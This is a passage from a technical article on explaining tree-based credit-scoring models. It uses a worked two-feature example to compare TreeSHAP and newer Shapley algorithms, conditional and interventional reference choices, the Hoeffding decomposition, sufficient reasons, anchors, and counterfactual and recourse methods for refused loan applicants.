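The sentence also doesn't mean that high utilisation makes people default, or that the lender was right to refuse her. "Average applicant" refers to the people in the training data. If the lender had trained the same trees on a riskier population, the branch weights and her shares would be different, even if every score stayed the same.

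### Same scores, different shares

A less obvious weakness of branch weights is that this form of Shapley value can explain equivalent trees differently, as Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. In the credit model, the four possible scores could come from one tree with four leaves instead of two trees, and that tree could split first on missed payments or first on utilisation. The two-tree model and both single-tree versions give every applicant the same score, but TreeSHAP divides the refused applicant's 1.915 differently for each.

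| Arrangement of the model | Missed payment | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The original two trees | 1.011 | 0.904 |
| One tree, missed payments first | 1.300 | 0.615 |
| One tree, utilisation first | 0.943 | 0.972 |

In the last version, utilisation has become the larger reason because the weight given to an unknown utilisation depends on where the tree splits on it. If the tree splits on utilisation at the root, an unknown utilisation counts as high with a weight of 35 per cent, the share of all applicants whose utilisation is high. If the split comes after the one on missed payments, the weight is 75 per cent, the share among people who have missed a payment. The two weights differ because the features are correlated.

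The uniqueness proof still holds, because rearranging the trees changes v. But consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it compares models only through v, and v computed with branch weights depends partly on how training arranged the splits. A lender could retrain its model, get identical scores, and send the same applicant a letter with the reasons in the opposite order. When two shares are as close as 1.01 and 0.90, it would be safer to name both features without ranking them.

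### Interaction values

A single share per feature also doesn't show how features interact. Missing a payment raises the applicant's log-odds by 1.2 if nothing else is known about her, but by only 0.823 if her high utilisation is already known. The difference, −0.377, is the interaction between the two features. It is negative because the two problems overlap, so each adds less to the estimate when the other is present.

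Lundberg and colleagues split the interaction equally between the two features, so each gets −0.189. Subtracting that from each feature's share leaves its main effect, which is 1.2 for the missed payment and 1.092 for utilisation. The main effects and the two interaction halves again add up to 1.915. With more than two features, a pair's interaction is a weighted average over all sets of the other features.

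Nadel and Wettenstein define the interaction without halving it, so their figure for this pair would be −0.377. Results from two software packages are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

To calculate these values, the computer runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once treating that feature as always known and once as always unknown, so the computing time is multiplied by the number of features. There is also much more to read, because a model with 79 features has 3,081 pairs. That list is too long for a refusal letter, but a developer can search it for patterns that can't be seen in the single shares.

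### Three medical datasets

Lundberg and colleagues introduced these tools in 2019 and demonstrated them on medical data, mostly by looking for patterns across the explanations of many individual cases. In the mortality model, being male always raised the predicted risk, and the interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap between men and women was widest at around age 60. The researchers thought heart disease in men was a plausible cause, although the values reflect only what the model had learned.

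The second dataset covered 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease. High white blood cell counts raised the predicted risk of kidney failure more when the patient also had high blood urea nitrogen, a sign of poor kidney function. That fits the idea that inflammation speeds up the disease.

The third demonstration is the most convincing because the researchers could check the answers. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years. They divided the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features to see which ones made the predictions better or worse. Error is not a sum over trees, so they needed a second algorithm, which compares each case with a sample of 200 others.

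Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the share attributed to room 6 jumped. The method also revealed two problems they had not introduced. A spike in the share for general anaesthesia led them to a temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records. A record of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it, which they traced to changes in technology and staffing for one heart procedure.

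### Algorithms of 2025 and 2026

TreeSHAP's running time grows with the square of the tree depth, D, and other researchers have tried to reduce it. Linear TreeSHAP, published in 2022, removes one factor of D by treating the totals for each size of set as the coefficients of a polynomial. It stores each polynomial's values at several points so that it can multiply polynomials quickly, and must finally convert these values back into coefficients using the inverse of a matrix.

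Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that this conversion can make the answer badly inaccurate. A matrix's condition number measures how much it can magnify small rounding errors, and the condition numbers here were already above 100,000 at a depth of 20. In their tests, the numerical error of Linear TreeSHAP was up to 10¹⁵ times that of their replacement, TreeGrad-Shap. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so even if TreeGrad-Shap is right to the last digit, an error 10¹⁵ times larger leaves hardly any correct digits.

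They tried two repairs. The first keeps the polynomials but moves the points to a circle in the complex plane, which lowers the condition number to 1. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang had independently had the same idea. This reduces the error, but in deep trees some numbers become too small for the computer to represent, and the error grows again.

TreeGrad-Shap, the second repair, avoids the conversion. Suppose each feature other than the missed payment is known with probability p. In the credit model, the expected effect of revealing the missed payment is 1.2 × (1 − p) + 0.823 × p. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1.01, the Shapley value. The expression is a straight line, so its average is its value at p = 0.5, and one calculation is enough. For a path with d different features, the line becomes a curve, but a method called Gauss-Legendre quadrature still gives the exact average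 using only d/2 (rounded up) well-chosen values of p.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses the same calculation for single features and extends it to interactions. Wettenstein and colleagues use eight values of p, however deep the tree. Eight values give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features. Longer paths introduce some error in theory, but using more values brought no practical improvement in their tests. On the hardest model they tried, the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, while the new method stayed accurate.

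They measured speed on 12 XGBoost models. On an ordinary processor, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP for single features, with a median of 3.8. For pairwise interactions, it was 3.8 to 58 times as fast. On graphics processors, it was faster than the earlier GPUTreeSHAP in every single-feature comparison but slower in three of the eleven comparisons for pairs. These are the developers' own tests, though Mitchell also co-wrote GPUTreeSHAP and had no obvious reason to understate its speed. The code for ordinary processors is already in XGBoost's source and was due in the release after version 3.2.0.

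Nadel and Wettenstein used a different method in a program called Woodelf, which turns each leaf into a statement in Boolean logic. Suppose the refused applicant is being compared with someone who has no missed payments and low utilisation. The leaf worth 0.6 in tree 1 is reachable only if her utilisation is known and her missed payment is not, which gives the statement "U and not M". A short formula then credits 0.3 to utilisation and −0.3 to the missed payment. The program adds up such terms for all the leaves without having to list the sets.

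Woodelf can also use branch weights, but its best-known timings are for comparisons with a background set of real cases, which is usually much slower. So the timings in the last row of the table below, from Nadel and Wettenstein, are for a different task from those in the rows above, which come from Wettenstein and colleagues.

| Task | Earlier program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 explanations, 10 trees of depth 6 | TreeSHAP: 0.004 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP: 0.002 seconds |
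| 1,000 explanations, 10,000 trees of depth 16 | TreeSHAP: 51.8 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP: 5.6 seconds |
| Pairwise interactions for 100 cases, 8,000 trees | TreeSHAP: 2.84 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP: 0.05 seconds |
| The same interactions on a graphics processor | GPUTreeSHAP: 0.07 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP: 0.16 seconds |
| 3 million cases against a background of 5 million | Best earlier method: 44 minutes | Woodelf: 162 seconds, or 16 on a graphics processor |

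Woodelf is impractical for very deep trees because its preparatory step grows exponentially with depth. Wettenstein, who worked on both programs, points this out in the later paper.

For a lender with shallow trees, the original TreeSHAP was fast enough to explain each refusal as it happened, and the numerical errors appear mainly in trees deeper than the lender's. The newer programs matter more to people who explain millions of cases or study interactions in large models. When the newer programs use branch weights, they compute the same quantity as TreeSHAP, so they also give the refused applicant different shares if someone rearranges the trees.

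## How the choice of comparison changes the reasons

TreeSHAP could reverse the refused applicant's reasons because whom it compares her with depends on the layout of the trees. A lender can instead choose the comparison group openly.

Every attribution divides the difference between one prediction and some other output among the features, so it depends on which output is used for comparison, much as everyday explanations depend on an unstated comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the choice of comparison among those that anyone who publishes attributions should report.

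### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

Suppose S is the set of known features, x_S is the applicant's values for them, and f is the model. There are three common ways to define v(S), the output when only S is known:

- Interventional: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, other features of X) over all applicants X
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over the applicants X who match x_S
- Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, other features of r), where r is one chosen case

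The interventional rule draws unknown features independently of the known ones. When only the missed payment is known, it gives high utilisation a weight of 35 per cent, the share among all applicants, so the output is 0.65 × (−1.1) + 0.35 × 0 = −0.715. The conditional rule uses 75 per cent, the share among people who have missed a payment, so the output is 0.25 × (−1.1) + 0.75 × 0 = −0.275. When only utilisation is known, the two rules give −0.960 and −0.686 respectively. Averaging over the two orders, as before, produces the first two rows below.

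| Comparison | Missed payment (M) | High utilisation (U) | Gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, interventional | 1.08 | 0.835 | 1.915 |
| All applicants, conditional | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.915 |
| Someone with neither problem (0,0) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Someone with only a missed payment (1,0) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Someone with only high utilisation (0,1) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the leading reason changes. If she asks why the lender approved a neighbour who had also missed a payment, the whole answer is her utilisation. If the neighbour instead had high utilisation like hers but had not missed a payment, the whole answer is her missed payment.

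The interventional row averages the answers to such questions across all applicants. Sixty per cent of applicants have neither problem, 20 per cent have only high utilisation, 5 per cent have only a missed payment, and 15 per cent have both, like her, and contribute nothing to the average. The missed payment counts for 1.4 in a comparison with the first group, 1.2 with the second and 0 with the third, so its average is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.08.

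Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour a single reference and prove a uniqueness result for it. Their proof takes the reference as given, so the user still has to choose one.

### The dispute over correlated features

The interventional and conditional rules agree only if the features are independent. Credit features rarely are, and researchers have argued for years about which rule is right. The first paper on SHAP, the family of methods that includes TreeSHAP, defined SHAP values with the conditional rule and used the interventional rule as a convenient approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional rule is the right definition.

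They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into a program. In life, missed payments and high balances may have a common cause, such as losing a job. Inside the program, the output depends only on the numbers entered, and an analyst can change one without changing the rest. To measure one entry's effect on the output, they argue, the analyst should therefore hold it fixed and let the others vary as they do in the whole population. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in the applicant's life.

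They support this with a model that copies its first feature and ignores its second. The two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional values credit all of this to the first feature, but conditional values credit 0.25 to each. The effect is smaller in the lender's population. Suppose a missed payment added 1.0 to the log-odds and the model ignored utilisation. The refused applicant's log-odds would be 0.8 above average, and conditional values would credit 0.11 of that to utilisation, because the chance of a missed payment is 43 per cent given her high utilisation, compared with 20 per cent overall.

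Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. The researchers think this could mislead an auditor who is checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic.

The opposing view is that such credit is useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that it can expose a proxy, as in redlining, where a borrower's neighbourhood stands in for race. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in a health survey of 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index credit because it was correlated with features in the model, and the researchers suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature. They concede that ordinary correlation analysis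 can detect it too. Correlation analysis is probably safer, since an auditor who sees only the conditional share for race cannot tell whether the model uses race directly or something correlated with it.

Interventional values have the same defect as shuffling a column, because they combine one person's values for the known features with other people's values for the unknown ones. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features in which many of the records the method has to score lie well outside the cloud of real cases. The credit model doesn't have this problem, because all four combinations exist there.

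Conditional values avoid impossible records but are hard to estimate. Suppose the lender records income to the dollar and no other applicant has exactly the same income. The only matching case is the applicant herself, so knowing her income is enough to determine her score. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of a person's values is unique, all the features receive equal shares, whatever the model does. An analyst can include near matches instead, but the shares then depend on how close a match must be to count. Even so, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as the standard one, while acknowledging that analysts usually have to approximate the distribution it needs.

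Chen and colleagues call interventional values true to the model, which suits a borrower, and conditional values true to the data, which suits a biologist. They also found that interventional values worked about as well as conditional ones in their search for relevant genes when they first trained a model that spread weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional distributions took six hours. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes the labels, arguing that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, but it similarly matches interventional values to a court and conditional values to a hospital.

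The argument for the interventional approach is stronger when the explanation is for a refused borrower, because a reason that cites a feature the model never used would misstate why she was refused.

### The Hoeffding decomposition

In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) proposes a way to ignore unused features without averaging over impossible records. The Hoeffding decomposition writes a model as the sum of a constant, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair of features, and so on for larger groups. Each effect must average to zero over the real population. A pair's effect must also average to zero among people who share a value of either feature, so it can contain nothing that the single-feature effects could cover. Only one set of effects meets these conditions.

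For the refused applicant, the constant is −1.915, the missed payment adds 1.072, high utilisation adds 0.923, and the pair subtracts 0.080, for a total of 0. The pair's effect is +0.24 for people with only a missed payment, so its average among everyone who has missed a payment is 0.75 × (−0.08) + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0, as required. These figures are the same for all three arrangements of the trees, even though her TreeSHAP shares differed between them.

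Real models have too many features for hand calculation, and nobody knows the exact distribution of the data. Bénard's program, TreeHFD, processes one tree at a time, cutting each feature's range at the tree's thresholds. It then looks for the effects on the resulting cells that best reproduce the tree's output while meeting the zero-average conditions in a sample of real cases. By default, it includes effects of single features and pairs of features, but not of larger groups.

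On nine public datasets, the effects TreeHFD found missed at most 3 per cent of the variation in the model's output. To test how well each method separated a pair's effect from the effects of its two features, Bénard measured the correlation between them, which should be zero. It was never above 0.07 for TreeHFD but reached 0.9 for TreeSHAP. In a simulation where he could work out the right answers, TreeSHAP's results were closer to the Hoeffding decomposition than to either interventional or conditional values. This suggests that many published TreeSHAP charts show neither of those two kinds of value.

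TreeHFD takes a lot of computation for deep trees, though boosted models usually have shallow ones. It handles correlated features well, but its constant is still the average over everyone, so it explains each prediction by comparison with that average. A borrower who wants to know how she differs from the people the lender approved needs a different reference.

### Comparing with applicants who just passed

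US rules on the reasons a lender must give for refusing an applicant mention comparing that applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, and with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how much it matters which passing applicants are used for the comparison in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

The credit model shows why it could. The applicants who pass narrowly have either only high utilisation, at −1.2, or only a missed payment, at −1.1. Those with only high utilisation are four times as common. If the lender averages over all of these applicants, the refused applicant's missed payment gets 0.96 and her utilisation 0.22. But the lender might prefer to compare her with the passing applicants whom the model treats most like her, meaning those who share the most leaves with her. Applicants with only a missed payment reach the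 same leaf of tree 1 as she does, while those with only high utilisation share no leaf with her. If the lender compares her only with the missed-payment applicants, her utilisation gets 1.1 and her missed payment gets nothing.

Sudjianto and Burakov ran this comparison on simulated credit records, so they knew each applicant's true risk. They generated six groups of fields from three hidden traits (financial stress, credit experience and eagerness for new credit): revolving credit such as cards, late payments, the age of the credit file, recent applications, instalment loans and public records. A formula then set each applicant's chance of default, which averaged 8.7 per cent. In each of five runs, they created 300,000 records, trained a boosted model on 100,000 of them and refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants.

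In each run, the researchers compared 400 refused applicants with people whose log-odds were no more than 0.3 below the cut-off. Each refused applicant had 50 references from this passing band, and the researchers averaged the single-reference Shapley values over them. Under one policy they drew the references at random, and under the other they took the people who shared the most leaves with the applicant.

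### Linked fields as one block

The researchers did not treat every field as a separate feature, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit and the three values have to be consistent. Suppose a passing applicant has a limit of $16,000, a balance of $8,000 and utilisation of 50 per cent. If the computer replaced only the balance with the refused applicant's $16,200, the new record would show a balance above the limit but utilisation of still only 50 per cent. No applicant could have such a record, so the model's score for it means little.

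Sudjianto and Burakov therefore moved balance, limit and utilisation together as one block. Six blocks give 64 combinations for each reference, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. A lender can't get the same result by running TreeSHAP on every field and adding up the shares in each block, because a block's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its fields' Shapley values.

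However, blocks make the reasons less specific. From a large share for revolving credit, the lender can't tell whether to write "your utilisation is too high", "your balance is too high" or "your limit is too low". The researchers also didn't check whether combinations across blocks were realistic, so blocks reduce the out-of-range problem but don't eliminate it.

### How often the leading reason changed

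Against the random references, late payments were the leading reason for 57 per cent of refused applicants and revolving credit for 26 per cent. When the researchers switched to similar references, the leading reason changed for 32 per cent of applicants. The most common change, from late payments to revolving credit, affected 11 per cent of applicants, and the reverse affected 5 per cent.

Errors in the model mattered much less. With the references held fixed, replacing the trained model with the true formula changed the leading reason for about 7 per cent of applicants, and retraining with two other boosting packages changed it for 3 to 6 per cent. The 32 per cent figure is specific to this simulation, which has much less missing data and month-by-month history than real credit files. Still, a lender that validates its model carefully without considering its choice of references may be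 overlooking the larger problem.

The study follows one refused applicant in detail. This person had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 limit.

| | Random passing references | Similar passing references |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Average credit limit | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Share with any account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
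| Applicant's late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Applicant's revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Applicant's file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other three blocks | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used their credit about as heavily as the applicant, so revolving credit explained almost nothing and late payments explained more than the whole gap. The similar references had all paid late too, but their utilisation was about half the applicant's, so revolving credit became the main reason. The 0.40 for file age looks odd because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers designed the simulation so that a young file lowers risk when utilisation is high, and the 0.40 is therefore not evidence that a long credit history hurts real borrowers.

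Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because it had the largest shift between the two blocks among applicants whose leading reason moved from late payments to revolving credit. Most applicants' shares would move less. But both columns correctly account for a gap of the same size, and the Shapley calculation gives no basis for preferring either. A lender that could choose the references after seeing the results could also choose which reason to give, so it would be fairer to set the policy in advance and tell applicants whom they were compared with.

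### A reason for a score gap and evidence about default

Sudjianto and Burakov separately measure how much a feature helps predict whether someone will repay, which even a well-chosen reason for a score gap does not show. Their measure, conditional weight of evidence, is the change in the log-odds of default when a lender who already knows the rest of the record learns one block of features. Suppose 10 per cent of people who match the applicant on all other features default, compared with 20 per cent of those who also match on revolving credit details. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or about 0.81.

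The two measures can differ widely. If applicants in the credit model default at exactly the predicted rates, about 44 per cent of people with a missed payment default, compared with 50 per cent of those who also have high utilisation. Learning that the refused applicant also has high utilisation therefore adds only 0.25 to her log-odds of default, because most people who have missed a payment have high utilisation. Yet utilisation accounts for the entire log-odds gap of 1.1 between her and a passing applicant with only a missed payment. Her missed payment adds 0.63 to the log-odds once her utilisation is known, but it explains none of that gap because both applicants have one.

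For the applicant in the study, the evidence was 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit. The calculation does not involve the passing applicants, so both figures stay the same whichever ones the lender uses for comparison. A risk analyst could reasonably worry more about the late payments even though the refusal letter, which compares the applicant with similar passing applicants, lists revolving credit first.

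Weights of evidence do not generally add up to a total, so they cannot replace attributions. If two fields record the same late payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, although together they may be very informative. Utilisation would likewise have zero weight if the lender treated it as separate from balance and limit, because those two already determine it.

The weights also depend on a comparison population, which usually includes only people the lender has granted loans to, because it sees repayment only on those loans. If its earlier policy turned away people with high utilisation, the remaining borrowers with similar records tend to have low utilisation and to default less. High utilisation then looks like stronger evidence against a new applicant. In the simulation, using only accounts approved under an earlier policy raised the average weight for refused applicants by 0.54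 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments.

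## Conditions that fix an outcome and changes that would reverse it

The lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are above −1.0 and approves everyone else, so many different estimates lead to the same decision. Shapley values divide up the estimate, but a refused borrower may care more about the decision. She may want to know which facts about her were enough to settle it and which changes would have reversed it.

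### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of an applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that leaving out any one value would break the guarantee.

In the credit model, the only sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal is the combination of her missed payment and high utilisation, because the lender approves people who have just one of the two. For an applicant with high utilisation and no missed payment, M = 0 alone guarantees approval.

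| Missed payment (M) | High utilisation (U) | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Approve | M = 0, or U = 0 | M and U together |
| 0 | 1 | Approve | M = 0 | M |
| 1 | 0 | Approve | U = 0 | U |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse | M = 1 with U = 1 | M, or U |

The last two columns determine each other. Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every set of changes that reverses the decision. Otherwise someone could make those changes while leaving the sufficient reason intact, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the entries in the last column necessary reasons.

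*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the decision. An applicant with no missed payments is certain to be approved, but her estimated probability of default may be 6 or 23 per cent. If the lender also used that estimate to set her interest rate, "you have never missed a payment" would explain the approval but not the rate.

### How a solver finds them

With two features, anyone can read the sufficient reasons off a table. For a larger model, a program translates the trees into logic. Each path becomes a statement such as "if M = 0 and U = 1, the output of tree 1 is 0.6", and another statement compares the sum of the outputs with the cut-off. The program then fixes some of the applicant's values, and a solver searches for an input that has those values but gets the other decision. If the solver proves that none exists, the fixed values guarantee the decision.

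To find one sufficient reason, the program starts with all the applicant's values and tries to drop them one at a time. For the approved applicant with high utilisation, it first drops U and checks whether any input with M = 0 is refused. None is, so U stays out. The program then drops M too, and the solver finds the refused case (1,1), so M goes back in. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

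A single query can be slow, though, because the solver has to consider all the trees together. It can't add up the highest leaf in each tree, since one leaf may require low utilisation and another high. A query on a single tree is fast, but even then, according to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), no efficient algorithm can always find the sufficient reason with the fewest features unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Dropping values one at a time may end with a longer reason than necessary. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives a small example in which a single case has one sufficient reason with two features and another with three.

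The guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur. Unless someone adds a rule linking utilisation, balance and limit, the solver may reject a reason that holds for every possible borrower because it fails for an impossible one with a high balance, a low limit and no utilisation. Sufficient reasons then become longer than they need to be.

### Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, are shorter because they only have to preserve the decision with high probability. The method runs the model on many variations of the applicant's record and looks for a short rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same, for example in 95 per cent of the variations. It does not need access to the trees, but it estimates the probability from a sample, so a rule may be less reliable than it seems.

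In the credit model, 75 per cent of applicants with a missed payment also have high utilisation, so the lender refuses 75 per cent of them. "Missed a payment" would be an anchor for the refusal at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 95. If the program instead drew utilisation from all applicants, the refusal rate would be only 35 per cent. Anchors therefore depend on the same choice about correlated features as Shapley values do. A low threshold can also mislead the refused applicant. If the lender told her only about the missed payment, she wouldn't learn that applicants with a missed payment but low utilisation were approved.

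### The logical case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that Shapley values are a flawed measure of importance because an irrelevant feature can get a larger share than a relevant one.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two yes-or-no features, where all four combinations are equally likely. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant.

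| Known about the case | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| First feature | 1 |
| Second feature | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature is the only one that matters to the guarantee, but its Shapley value is 0, because revealing it first raises the output by 0.25 and revealing it second lowers the output by 0.25. The second feature has a Shapley value of 0.25, because revealing it first raises the output by 0.5 and revealing it second changes nothing.

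The first feature's share is zero because its effects cancel out. Its share is +0.5 relative to a case where both features are 0, and −0.5 relative to a case where only the second is 1. Averaging over the whole population hides both effects, so it is worth checking individual references before concluding that a feature with a share of zero had no influence.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every function of four yes-or-no features, except the two whose output never changes. In 62 per cent of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant feature had the largest share for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs. Across all the functions, the first problem affected about 10 per cent of inputs and the second about 0.16 per cent. Trained models are not a random selection of such functions, so these figures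 don't show how often a lender would run into either problem.

For the credit model's approved applicant with high utilisation, the interventional Shapley values are −0.25 for her clean payment record and +0.965 for her utilisation. Utilisation gets nearly four times the share, although it is irrelevant to her approval. Both values are correct, because her high utilisation did push her estimate well above the average, just not far enough for the lender to refuse her. If an analyst divides up the decision instead, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the values become −0.175 for the payment record and +0.025 for utilisation. The payment record now ranks first, although utilisation still gets a small share.

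One reply to the critics is that the two methods are used to answer different questions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They prove that the smallest sets of changes that reverse a prediction never include an irrelevant feature, and conclude that such a feature should be given zero importance. Their argument is convincing for a borrower who wants a different decision, but not for a risk analyst who wants to know why an estimate is high, because it assumes without proof that only the decision matters.

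The critics now accept a second reply, that the fault lies in v, the function that defines the output when only some features are known. *The Explanation Game* (2025) makes this point, and Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the outcome and to 0 if they don't. The approved applicant's payment record then gets 1 and her utilisation 0, while the refused applicant's two features get one half each. These corrected scores never credit an irrelevant feature, but they don't measure how close an applicant was to the cut-off.

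Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong, because the average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset about irises. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its many uses in leading journals, and rightly answer that popularity can't establish rigour. But some of those uses had independent checks. Lundberg and colleagues, for example, used Shapley values on a hospital model to find operating-room labels they had swapped themselves. The critique is a good reason not to read a feature's large share as proof that the feature was needed for the decision, but a weaker reason to stop using Shapley values to look for faults in a model.

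### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant can get a more practical answer from the last column of the first table, which lists what would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by the nearest input that would have led to a different one. As an optimisation problem, this is:

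minimise d(x, x′) over all permitted x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the changed record, h is the decision, and the distance d measures the size of the change. The answer can be as short as "with utilisation below 50 per cent, you would have passed", and the lender doesn't have to disclose its model. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that telling people how different inputs would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation.

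For models with smooth outputs, Wachter et al. replaced the condition with a penalty. The computer minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and λ is a weight that increases until the result is close enough to y′. It uses gradient descent, changing each feature a little in the direction that reduces the total.

This fails for trees because their output changes in jumps. Suppose the lender's trees treat utilisation above 50 per cent as high and the applicant is at 80. At 79 or 81 she would still fall in the same leaves, so the gradient is zero and does not reveal the threshold at 50. Even for models with useful gradients, Vidal and Ferry report that the method can miss an existing counterfactual or suggest a much larger change than necessary.

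Integer programming handles the jumps directly. Vidal and Ferry describe a formulation called OCEAN, which Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021. One unit of "flow" enters each tree at the root, and yes-or-no variables force all of it left or right at every question, so it reaches exactly one leaf. Further constraints ensure that the paths through all the trees match a single set of feature values. The program adds up the values of the leaves reached, requires the total to be on the desired side of the cut-off, and minimises the distance. A solver explores partial choices and discards any that cannot lead to a smaller distance than the best solution so far. When it finishes, it has either found the nearest counterfactual or proved that none exists.

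For the refused applicant, the solver would test three alternatives. Removing the missed payment gives −1.2, lowering utilisation gives −1.1, and doing both gives −2.7. All three pass. If each change counts equally, the first two are equally close to the original application.

The exact method is slow but often feasible. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) report in *CERBO* that it took a median of 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person, depending on the dataset, while a heuristic search took 10 milliseconds or less. On the models they had trained themselves, the heuristic search found a suitable change for 77 per cent of the refused people they checked, while the exact method found that 79 per cent had one. A lender could therefore start with the heuristic search and use the exact method only before telling someone that no change would help.

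### From a counterfactual to recourse

"You would have passed without the missed payment" is true, but the applicant can't change the past. Recourse means a change she could make. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) searches for such changes in linear models with an integer program, which can hold some features fixed, allow others to move in only one direction, and give each feature its own penalty for changing. Researchers have since added similar constraints to programs for trees. If the missed payment is held fixed, the refused applicant's only option is to lower her utilisation.

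*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) lists the conditions for such advice to be useful, all of which credit decisions can violate. A change in a feature must correspond to a clear action in the real world. The training data must provide enough information to compare changes in different features. The features must matter only to the decision at hand. The model must be stable over time, have only two outcomes, and be monotonic, so that moving a feature further in the recommended direction never worsens the outcome.

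A program can't compare $1,000 of income with 10 points of utilisation until someone puts them on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. Hossain and colleagues measure how many percentiles the person would move, so going from the 60th to the 50th percentile counts as a distance of 0.1. Both scales show how unusual a change is, but not how hard it is for a particular borrower. They can also be badly wrong. On a set of US census records, an earlier method of smoothing the percentiles treated raising capital gains from 0 to 1 as almost no change. The researchers' own model then appeared to offer nearly everyone an easy way to a better result, which they did not count.

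The total effort for several changes also depends on how the program combines their scores. If paying down a card and raising income each have an effort score of 0.15, adding the scores gives 0.30, while counting only the largest gives 0.15. With a limit of 0.2, the plan is allowed only under the second rule.

Several equally small changes might each reverse a loan denial, and the lender chooses which one to tell the applicant. One applicant might find it easier to pay down a credit card, another to close a recent loan. Showing a few options lets the applicant choose, although a long list is harder to use.

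A nearby input may also be impossible unless the program has rules for linked fields such as utilisation, balance and limit. OCEAN can also reject unusual combinations with an isolation forest, a set of trees that identifies outliers by how few splits it takes to separate them from the rest of the data.

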